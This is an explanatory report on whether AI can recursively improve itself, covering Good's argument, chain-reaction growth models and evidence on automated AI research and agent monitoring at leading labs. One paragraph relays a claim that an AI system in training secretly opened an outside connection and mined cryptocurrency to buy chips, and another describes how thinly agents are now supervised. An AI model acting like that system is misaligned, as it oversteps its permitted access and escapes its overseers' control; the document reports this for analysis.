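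Compilers are a good test of how far self-improvement can go, because a compiler can translate its own source code. Suppose programmers write an improved compiler that produces faster code. They translate it with the old compiler, then use the result to translate the same source code again. The second copy runs faster than the first because the improved compiler produced it. A third round produces an exact copy of the second, with no further gain, because nobody has changed the source code.

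An AI system that did AI research would change that text. So the history of compilers supports the critic's claim that software has long helped to write software, but it doesn't show that AI will stop improving at the same point. Premise 1 still holds in a narrower form, which is that people supplied nearly all the new ideas until recently.

### Whether AI can do the work

Good's argument for premise 2 is almost true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. The argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, or that today's systems are close to being one. It also doesn't justify his word "unquestionably", since each improvement might be harder to find than the last, a possibility that economists and AI researchers have modeled mathematically.

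The Persuasion critic argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and comes in many forms, so trying to rank machines against people is pointless. This is a fair objection to Good's definition, but premise 2 doesn't depend on that definition. It only requires AI to be good at particular jobs, such as writing training software, running experiments and working out why a model failed, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. AlphaEvolve, for example, reduced Gemini's training time.

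Raskin says that people he knows inside AI companies no longer write much code themselves but direct AI systems that write it. This is second-hand, and writing code is only part of research. Someone must also choose which experiments to run with a limited number of chips, and notice when a good result comes from a faulty test. Good expected a stage like this, in which people and machines would do their best work in close partnership. The evidence therefore supports premise 2 for some of the work, but how much of that work AI now does has to be measured.

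### Whether people can drop out

People still supply AI development with chips, money, goals and permission. Following a published estimate, Good valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million. He jokingly valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", but doubted that anyone would raise more than £100 million to build one. In an Econlib comment on Harari's essay, the economist Pierre Lemieux noted that training GPT-4 may have cost $100 million and argued that costs rise faster than intelligence does.

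Harris's own account of how AI improves also involves people at every stage. A company releases an impressive model and attracts users. It uses its user numbers to raise billions from investors, then buys chips, hires engineers, and trains a better model. Users could leave, and investors could refuse to fund the company. If this cycle drives AI forward, AI's improvement still depends on human decisions.

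Defenders of premise 3 can reply, as a reader of Lemieux's article suggested, that AI might be used to improve AI, which would lower the costs Lemieux worried about. They can also argue that a single permission can cover many decisions. If a company gives its agents a budget and tells them to improve a training method for a month, the agents may make thousands of decisions after people have made only one. The company can stop the work, but only if someone notices a reason to.

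An AI system might even acquire some resources without permission. Good imagined a machine that would improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". Raskin says that during training at the Chinese company Alibaba, an AI system secretly opened a connection to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency to buy more chips. The company's security team at first suspected a hacker. The behaviour is alarming, but it does not by itself show the purpose that Raskin describes, and mining some cryptocurrency falls far short of obtaining the data centre that a leading model requires.

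A stronger reply is that people can make every decision and still not control the outcome. Raskin describes executives who believe that if they slow down, a less responsible company will take the lead. Each could stop their own company's work, but not the others'. The builders of nuclear arsenals also faced this problem of competition. It is a reason to fear that nobody will slow AI down, but it doesn't show that AI can do without people.

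Premise 3 is therefore the weakest of the four at present. It is most plausible for software improvements, which agents can test on chips a company already owns, and much less plausible for improvements that require new factories, because people have to build those, which takes years.

### Whether institutions depend on people setting the pace

Some institutions rely on slow change. The committees behind the National Electrical Code, for example, revise it every three years. Suppose some measure of a technology's power doubles every *d* years and officials revise its rules every *T* years. Between revisions, the technology becomes 2^(*T*/*d*) times as powerful. With a three-year cycle, it becomes twice as powerful if the doubling time is three years, and 2⁹, or 512, times as powerful if the doubling time is four months. In the second case, the rules apply to a technology that officials never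 examined, so faster change alone is enough to make the institution useless.

The formula doesn't include who does the research. A code revised every three years would fail just as badly if human engineers doubled AI's power every four months, and it might work if AI redesigned itself slowly. Critics of the nuclear and electrical precedents could therefore make much of their case from the pace of AI alone, without predicting that people will stop doing the research.

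However, self-improvement could also make it harder for a regulator to learn why a model is safe. A regulator who licenses a reactor asks the applicant's engineers to explain why the design is safe. If AI systems had done most of the design work on a new model, the company's staff might not understand it well enough to give a good explanation, however long the regulator waited.

Other safeguards depend much less on people keeping up. Engineers have long known that some failures happen too fast for human operators to stop, so a circuit breaker cuts the current automatically, and a reactor's safety system can drive in the control rods within seconds. Congress responded to the 2003 blackout by making reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. The automatic devices handle fast accidents, but they don't address rapid invention, and they depend on the kind of measurable limit that AI still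 lacks.

Under liability law, a court makes a company pay for a harmful product after the harm occurs, and the court need not have foreseen the product. This helps little if the harm is a catastrophe, but a change in who designed the product does not by itself stop the rule from working. Premise 4 is therefore true of some institutions and false of others.

### Whether the precedents fail

Premise 5 is therefore too strong. Even if AI began to improve itself without human decisions, the argument would count only against precedents that rely on people to set the pace or explain the design. A safety code could require new tests after each large gain in ability instead of on a set date. A licence could require a company to get approval before letting AI systems redesign their successors unsupervised. These changes might not be enough, but they would adapt old institutions instead of discarding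 them.

The people who made the contrast famous mostly do not draw the conclusion either. Immediately before saying that nukes cannot produce more powerful nukes, Harari recalled that states had reshaped the international order after 1945 to control nuclear technology. He then compared AI with medicines, which companies must test before they sell them. He saw self-improvement as a reason to act quickly, but his proposed remedy doesn't address it very well. He wanted to ban the public release of powerful new AI tools until they were safe while letting research continue, and an AI that began to redesign itself would probably do so inside a laboratory.

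Raskin also takes lessons from nuclear history. He credits *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched, with depressing President Reagan and making agreement with the Soviet Union easier to reach. This oversimplifies the history, since the 1986 Reykjavik summit ended without a deal and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came a year later. But his lesson, that shared fear can bring rivals together, does not depend on whether a technology can improve itself.

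According to the education writer Wally Boston, Suleyman wants AI to be contained, meaning that society keeps control of it through technical, cultural, legal and political measures that support one another. Boston's summary describes nuclear weapons as among the most contained technologies in history, though still not fully contained. On that view, nuclear containment has partly succeeded, and that success may be harder to repeat with AI.

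A more ambitious answer is to make governance faster. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called for "self-improving governance". Governments could use AI to test new models, monitor data centres or draft rules. Good had already hoped that the machine itself would explain how to control it, but people would then have to trust the advice of the system they were trying to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, also warns that some of the problems rapid progress would bring, such as new weapons and AI-backed autocracies, cannot always be left for later AI systems to solve.

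For now, the objections to premise 3 also indicate where rules could work. As long as AI companies need people to sell them chips, lend them money and authorise their experiments, governments can attach conditions to the sales, loans and authorisations. An AI system that no longer needed one of these would escape the conditions on it, but might still be subject to the others.

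## Self-improvement modelled as a chain reaction

Whether Good's intelligence explosion could happen depends on whether improvements in AI speed up research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Physicists in the 1940s faced a similar question about neutrons in uranium, and several researchers have applied their method to AI.

### The Chicago pile

With a multiplication factor of k, one fission leads to k more in the next generation and kⁿ after n generations. In a bomb, k can be about 2 and a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. After eighty generations, which take less than a millionth of a second, one fission has led to 2⁸⁰ more, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

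A reactor needs a k only slightly above 1 to start. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In his essay *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives k for the experiment as 1.0006 and says that the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

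At that k, the intensity takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause another fission or are lost within about a thousandth of a second. But about 0.65 per cent of neutrons emerge late, when fragments of the split nuclei decay over the following seconds or minutes, and these delayed neutrons made the average generation about a hundred times longer. Without them, the intensity would have doubled roughly every second, too fast for someone moving a control rod by hand.

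The quick, or prompt, neutrons gave a multiplication factor of only 0.9935 × 1.0006, or about 0.994. They could not sustain the reaction by themselves, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. This protection disappears when k reaches about 1.0065. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a reactor beyond that point explodes. Such a reactor can destroy itself in a power surge, but it does not go off like an atomic bomb. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* also stresses that Fermi's team knew about delayed neutrons in advance, rather than discovering them by accident.

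Yudkowsky's essay focuses on the small difference between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. Adding one more layer of uranium, or pulling a control rod out another foot, turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows. He called the analogy with self-improving AI "inexact" and left readers to work it out. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) takes up the underlying question and identifies the key issue as the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. The paper's announcement, *New report*, asks whether such a process would "die out or blow up". The pile shows that gradual changes can have an abrupt effect, but it provides no evidence that AI research is near a threshold. To judge whether it is, we need an equation for research and some idea of the numbers in it.

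### A growth equation for research

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of software, measured by how much useful work an AI system gets out of each chip, and R is the research effort to improve the software. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

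Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ/A^β. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as A rises, so a company that wants steady progress has to keep hiring. If AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all the research instead, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the same substitution but uses r for a different quantity from the one below.

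Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. At r = 1.2, doubling cumulative research makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.3 times as much research in the same time. The next doubling requires only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time.

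If β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year, then at r = 1.2 the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2 with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. The tenth takes less than four months, and all ten take just under six years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the last, the tenth takes three and a half years, and all ten take about twenty. Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the first case it makes λ larger than 1, which economists usually rule out. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on r, while how strongly it does so also depends on β.

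r and k both have a threshold at 1, but they don't mean quite the same thing. When k is slightly above 1, the reaction in a pile grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Software grows exponentially when r is exactly 1, and faster than exponentially when r is above 1. Below the threshold, the reaction in a pile dies out, whereas software continues to improve at a falling rate. At r = 1.2, A reaches infinity in the equation after 7.7 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

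The equation also treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly calls the result a "labour explosion", because the equation describes more AI workers, not necessarily cleverer ones. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent.

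### Chips, experiments and the work left to people

Researchers hold the number of chips fixed to find out whether software progress could accelerate by itself, but companies buy more chips as their AI earns more money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this as a second feedback loop, which they expect to be slower. This loop makes acceleration easier because research effort can then grow through more chips as well as better software.

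The need for experiments makes acceleration harder. An AI researcher may think of a better training method in seconds, but testing it takes chips, which more efficient thinking does not supply. Suppose that 1 per cent more AI labour adds only half a per cent to effective research effort because experiments limit the gain. R then varies as the square root of A, and λ/β has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, so a return of 1.2 would be far too low.

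Nobody knows how severe this limit is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power. Labour seemed to be an easy substitute when they counted all research computing, but it could not replace computing at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of leading models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

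Some discoveries also help little without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes that help equally at any scale contributed only a factor of about 2.6. If that pattern continues, a company with a fixed supply of chips could have thousands of AI systems doing research and still run short of improvements it can use.

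Human labour is another possible limit. If people must still do a tenth of the research, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, the company can move all its human researchers onto that tenth and do at most ten times as much research, however fast its AI works. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can substitute for one another more easily, which raises the limit to about 370 times as much. In both cases, research can't accelerate indefinitely unless AI takes over more of the remaining work. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself, because it spreads the same chips over more kinds of work. In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does and learn new ones, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

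### Two estimates of the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives the size of the further efficiency gain relative to the initial one. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration.

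They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

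The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which puts the product around the loop at just under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

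Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which makes their conclusion safer for the period as a whole. But the average could hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. They believe that the effect per point has been growing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

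Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether the loop would sustain itself if past trends continued until AI did nearly all the research. For his first condition, efficiency, he estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a return of 1.07.

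Tadepalli's second condition concerns how quickly AI takes over new tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1.

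That number relies on a small sample, because only 15 of the tasks he uses take people longer than four hours. When he also includes tasks that take one to four hours, the share of remaining work that each doubling automates falls to about 30 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, the return would be about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

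Both point estimates are above the threshold, but their 95 per cent intervals (0.60 to 8.22 for new tasks and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency) include values below it. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for finding the weaker condition, which was efficiency in 80 per cent of them.

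The efficiency estimate depends heavily on how Tadepalli measures progress and research effort. He averages four measures of progress and gives half the weight to one based on the prices of running openly available models. Using that measure alone would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.36. Using only the part of past progress that did not depend on scale would lower it to about 0.1. His model also leaves out experiments, which he acknowledges could be among the biggest obstacles. If computing for experiments counts as research effort, he puts the growth of that effort at 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the return falls from 1.07, above the threshold, to 0.8, below it.

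| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the loop sustain itself now? | Would it, once AI did nearly all the research? |
| Return to research | 1 | 1.07 |
| Gain in research effort from 1% better software | About 0.6% | Approaches 1% |
| Result | Below the threshold | Near it, with wide uncertainty |

The two papers reach different results mainly because they cover different periods. Their estimates of the return to research are close, and replacing 1 with 1.07 in the first paper would lower the required gain per point only from about 15 to 14 per cent. People still do much of the research today, so a 1 per cent improvement in software adds only about 0.6 per cent to research effort. In the long run that Tadepalli considers, AI does almost all the research, so the same improvement adds the full 1 per cent. The papers also measure different kinds of efficiency.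 Cunningham and colleagues look at the computing needed to train a model, and Tadepalli mainly at the computing needed to run one.

Both papers could be right, since the loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 but become strong enough as AI companies automate more of their research. A government might conclude that it had nothing to prepare for if it read only the first paper, or overlook how much automation has to happen first if it read only the second.

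Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should slow gains in efficiency. In his model, cutting the return by about 6 per cent from his baseline would be enough, but the cut would have to be about 60 per cent if the true return were at the top of his interval. Setting a sensible limit would therefore require much better measurements.

### How long each cycle takes

Slower steps may limit the pace of AI research, much as a small minority of delayed neutrons set the pace of the reaction in Fermi's pile. Ord points out that an agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, while better methods for the first stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks the fastest of these improvement loops would soon stop producing gains unless the model itself improved, in which case the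 slower loops limit the pace. AI would lose that protection if the fast loops became self-sustaining without a new training run.

Ord borrows the term "generation time" from nuclear physics and population biology for the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes. Suppose AI systems doing research double computer speeds in two years and then, running on the faster machines, double them again in one year, then in six months, and so on. After four years they would have doubled speeds infinitely many times. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. If every cycle takes three months, only 16 fit into four years, so growth over that period must be finite.

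Growth could still be very fast. If each cycle adds A² to A, then A goes from 2 to 6, 42 and 1,806 in three cycles. Ord thinks automation will more likely shorten the cycle until something stops it from shrinking further. Progress would accelerate until then, continue as a fast exponential and finally level off. He considers even a tenfold speed-up without lasting acceleration dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

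Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest to defining an equivalent of k for AI. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research becomes. He counts only the benefit that reaches the next system, since some may be lost, for instance because human reviewers can't check all the AI's work. If the number is above 1, gains build on one another from cycle to cycle.

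In Burtsev's basic model, more money and staff speed up research without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that a chain reaction is under way, and a chain reaction may at first look like ordinary progress. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle becomes the main limit. An extra improvement is then multiplied by the reproduction number once per cycle, just as fissions grow as kⁿ. With a reproduction number of 1.2, its effect doubles in about 1.9 years if the cycle takes six months, and in less than four months if it takes one month.

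Burtsev also shows that companies could cross the threshold together even if none has crossed it alone. Take two companies, each with a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the combined number is 1.1. In the same way, neither piece of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb could sustain an explosive reaction alone. An inspector who checked each company separately could conclude that both were safely below the threshold and miss that they had crossed it together.

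The results of his simulations depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Making the feedback five times stronger cuts the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from nearly twelve years to less than six months. He chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities and placed both milestones on an arbitrary scale, so these figures can't be used to predict when either will arrive.

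### Where the comparison breaks down

Fermi could track k as it approached 1. In a pile below the threshold, neutrons from a steady source multiply by a factor of 1/(1 − k), so the neutron count climbs steeply as k nears 1. His team took measurements as the pile grew and could predict how many more layers it needed to reach the threshold. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure r. They infer it from staff numbers, test scores and prices, often from different years, and Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency progress alone vary by a factor of ten.

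Neutrons are also easy to count, whereas AI ability has no natural unit. Ord notes that the progress of chess programs looks linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The task length that METR measures could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the tests, even if the model were still worse than a person at learning something new. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about whether it is accelerating because they use different scales.

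A reactor's k changes as its fuel heats up and burns, but engineers can measure these effects and calculate them in advance, whereas r may change for reasons nobody can foresee. Some gains are also limited. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already running at half its maximum efficiency can at most double it. Acceleration could end when such gains run out, and start again after a new discovery. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens afterwards.

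Much of the evidence also comes from before AI did a significant share of the research. Three of the four measures that Tadepalli averages rely on progress in the decade or so after 2012, so they show how quickly human researchers found ideas and how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues likewise assume that research by AI would face the same difficulties as research by people. AIs might exhaust the easy ideas sooner because many copies of one model think alike, or they might find ideas that people would have missed.

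## How much AI development now runs without people

The second premise of the argument from self-improvement was that AI can do the work of improving AI. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls their releases of information "patchy" and "voluntary". The companies also report different statistics, and Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed standard.

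AI development involves writing code, running experiments, choosing which questions to study, and deciding whether to train or release a model. By late 2026, leading companies had handed most of the coding and much of the experimenting to AI. People still chose most of the questions and made the decisions about training and release.

### Writing code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts a line as Claude's only if company records trace it to Claude. The rest includes code that other programs generated automatically, so people typed less than 20 per cent.

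The share of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on them, so Claude's work did not save that much time.

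Engineers still tell Claude what to build, but they now share the work of reviewing the result with an automated Claude reviewer, which reads proposed changes before they are added to the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website. Human review has become a bottleneck, which gives the company a reason to do less of it.

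### Running experiments

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures don't show how much faster it can train its real models, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code left. The task also suits AI because a model can rewrite the code, time it and try again without needing a person to check the result.

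Another Anthropic trial, also published in April, gave Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

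Agents seem to do worse when they have no such score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, but the judges knew the questions well and no AI company was evaluating its own work.

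OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. That figure excludes tasks that failed even with help. OpenAI's next goal is much more ambitious: an AI researcher by March 2028.

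### Loops that level off

Some researchers have tried to make AI systems improve without any human involvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed these attempts and found that most soon stop making progress. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, models often make their answers worse by revising them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more sophisticated system, rewrites the software around a model, but it relies on tests that people designed. Training each generation of models on the previous generation's output causes model collapse, in which the outputs gradually lose variety.

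Zhang and colleagues suspect that these failures have a common cause. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines at least as complex. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. To cross it, a system would have to simulate its own workings well enough to judge a proposed change, and they find no evidence that any current language model can do this.

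Their proofs concern idealised programs, and AI research probably doesn't need this ability. Human engineers can't simulate a language model in their heads either. They improve it by trying changes and measuring the results, which AI agents can also do. Many of the loops in the review left the underlying model unchanged, whereas AI companies keep training new models with more chips and fresh data. The review is therefore good evidence that a model can't improve itself for long in isolation, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company supplies new tests and equipment.

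### Choosing questions

Anthropic tested whether Claude has the judgement that research requires, using real sessions in which its researchers had investigated a problem with Claude's help. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The idea from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 per cent of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

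These moments favour the models, because Anthropic chose ones where the person had done badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming every decision is either poor or strong, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The improvement since November is evidence of progress, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

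The test also doesn't cover the choice of what to investigate. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It doubts that this will hold AI back for long, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be so, but Anthropic says in the same article that it now has far more ideas than it can pursue. Choosing well matters more when there are many ideas and too few chips to test them all.

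### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tried to combine these different jobs into one index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

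Anthropic rated none of its AI R&D work at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. The article also says that Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that it acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. A model might give too much credit to work like its own, though a constant bias would not explain why the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 to 26 per cent.

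Some people have extrapolated from this rise. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that full automation could be close by the end of that year. But many tasks may have been just short of AL4 in February, so a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to that level at once. The step from AL4 to AL5 also differs in kind, because it requires people to stop supervising.

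*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures that do not depend on anyone's rating of a task. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, which should rise if AI replaces researchers. That share would also rise if a company bought more chips to train larger models, so it should be used alongside other measures.

People can supervise AI agents while checking very few of their individual actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, far too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw roughly 50 of them. People still set the agents'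 tasks, but they mostly no longer watch how the agents carry them out.

### The effect on the pace of research

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes tests of the model, reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace that Anthropic could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, the card did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records, including test scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast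 since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

METR's finding and the system card's are closer than they look. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top, so AI alone may or may not have doubled the pace. METR also had results from newer models, which the company had not released.

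Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 people on research teams was a fourfold gain in productivity. By October, users of the most capable internal model put their gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and because a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

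The formula that explains why office workers save little time with AI applies here too. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged. The whole then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half. A company's researchers can therefore feel ten times as productive while its pace only doubles.

METR's estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, as one would expect if AI were improving mainly at work that is easy to score. But he was writing about a different company, two months before METR published its findings.

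Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

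Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers rather than working by itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training without help. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. A doubled pace also does not show that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, and Tadepalli's simulations were evenly split on that question.

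### Deciding to train, release or stop

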